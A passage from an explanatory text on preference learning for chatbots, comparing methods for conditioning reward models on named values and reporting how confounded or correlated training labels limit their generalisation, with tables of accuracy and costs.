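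A reward model may also receive the context and fail to use it. Pitis and colleagues told models to prefer bad answers, which should have reversed most of their choices on Chatbot Arena. The original 7-billion-parameter model still agreed with the human votes 65% of the time. Their own model, which they had trained to follow context, agreed 52% of the time, so it was still far from reversing its preferences.

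### When the prompt gives away the aim

A model can learn to ignore the named value if the prompt always reveals which value applies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with HH-RLHF and the labels that Siththaranjan and colleagues had generated for the opposite aim, so each comparison had one label for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

Each reward model was trained on 30,000 comparisons and was always given the aim that each label reflected. The training sets differed in how often the aim matched the kind of prompt, as it does when responses to a request meant to provoke harm are judged on harmlessness. In the original HH-RLHF data, the two always match. If they match only half the time, the prompt gives no clue to the aim.

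The simplest reward model received the aim as an extra input. A more elaborate one had a separate output for each aim. During its training, a second network learned to predict the aim from the reward model's internal representation of the answer, while the reward model learned to make that prediction harder. This encouraged the reward model to discard clues about the kind of prompt. The table shows how often each model agreed with the labels on new comparisons.

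| How often aim and prompt match in training | Simple model, matching aims | Simple model, swapped aims | Elaborate model, matching aims | Elaborate model, swapped aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

When aim and prompt always matched in training, both models were only slightly better than guessing on swapped aims. Their training data always included the aim, but never a case in which it made a difference. The elaborate design didn't help until a tenth of the training labels had swapped aims, which was enough to bring it more than halfway to its best result. An AI model generated the swapped labels, so some of the remaining errors may be in the labels.

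Kobalczyk and van der Schaar illustrate the same confounding with medical experts and ordinary users, but in their example the confounded variable is expertise instead of the aim. The same could happen with attitudes to risk. If bold people mostly ask about start-ups and cautious people mostly ask about pensions, the training data could label every user's attitude and still contain little evidence about what a cautious person wants to hear about a start-up. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary test data would still look fine, because the test questions would follow the same pattern.

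A reward model with this flaw works well as long as people keep asking the same kinds of question, but it fails on unfamiliar combinations of aim and prompt, which is when naming the aim ought to help.

In Kim and Lee's method, if most of the comparisons assigned to truthfulness come from factual questions, the truthfulness expert will learn little about being truthful in other kinds of conversation. VCD avoids this problem by storing every scenario under both preferences, and Dai and colleagues avoid it by ranking the same answers for both aims.

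Values can also be hard to separate because they usually appear together in answers. In UltraFeedback, scores for truthfulness and following instructions correlate at 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar created labels from a weighted sum of these two scores, with three-quarters of the weight on following instructions, and trained reward models on the labels alone. When the two qualities had a correlation of 0.6 in the training data, the models were 67.8% accurate on similar comparisons, but 59.7% accurate on comparisons where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

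Only comparisons of that second kind show how the labels weigh one quality against the other. If differences in the two scores follow a bell curve with correlation $\rho$, the share of such comparisons is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi},$$

which is 50% for unrelated qualities, about 30% for a correlation of 0.6 and 14% for 0.9. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend generating pairs of answers that differ in one respect at a time, and asking people to explain their choices. This costs more per label than recording whatever users happen to prefer, but ordinary data contain few of the comparisons that matter most.

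### Who chooses the value, and what it costs

Each of these methods leaves someone to decide which value applies when the chatbot is in use.

| Method | What the data must include | Main extra cost | Who chooses in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Two rankings per pair and a safety mark per answer | More annotation and a second scoring model | The developer, by limiting harm |
| Kim and Lee | A score for every answer on every value | 15–19% more computing time than DPO | Whoever writes the target scores in the prompt |
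| Wang and colleagues | Answers for both sides of each scenario | Writing the second answer | The user, or a model that infers their preference |
| Pitis and colleagues | The context behind each label | Writing or inferring contexts | Whoever supplies the context |

Labels are harder to get than computing time. Wang and colleagues trained on only about 1,000 examples, and Kim and Lee's full method took 38.9 hours of processor time for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 33.9 for DPO. UltraFeedback already has scores for four values, but none of them concerns risk, so a developer who wanted separate data on boldness and caution would need new ratings or new answers.

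Asking users to state their preference is the simplest solution for career advice. A user can say they have two children and little appetite for risk, and a model trained on both sides can account for this. But people don't always know how cautious they are, and the same person may want bold advice about a career and careful advice about a mortgage. Wang and colleagues infer preferences from three past choices, so users don't have to state them, but this could apply outdated preferences to a new decision. They acknowledge that their method doesn't yet track how preferences change over time.

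Letting users choose is a bad idea when the value protects other people. If users could prompt a chatbot to put helpfulness above harmlessness, someone planning a burglary would do so. A limit set by the developer is safer in such cases, though users who disagree with it can't change it.
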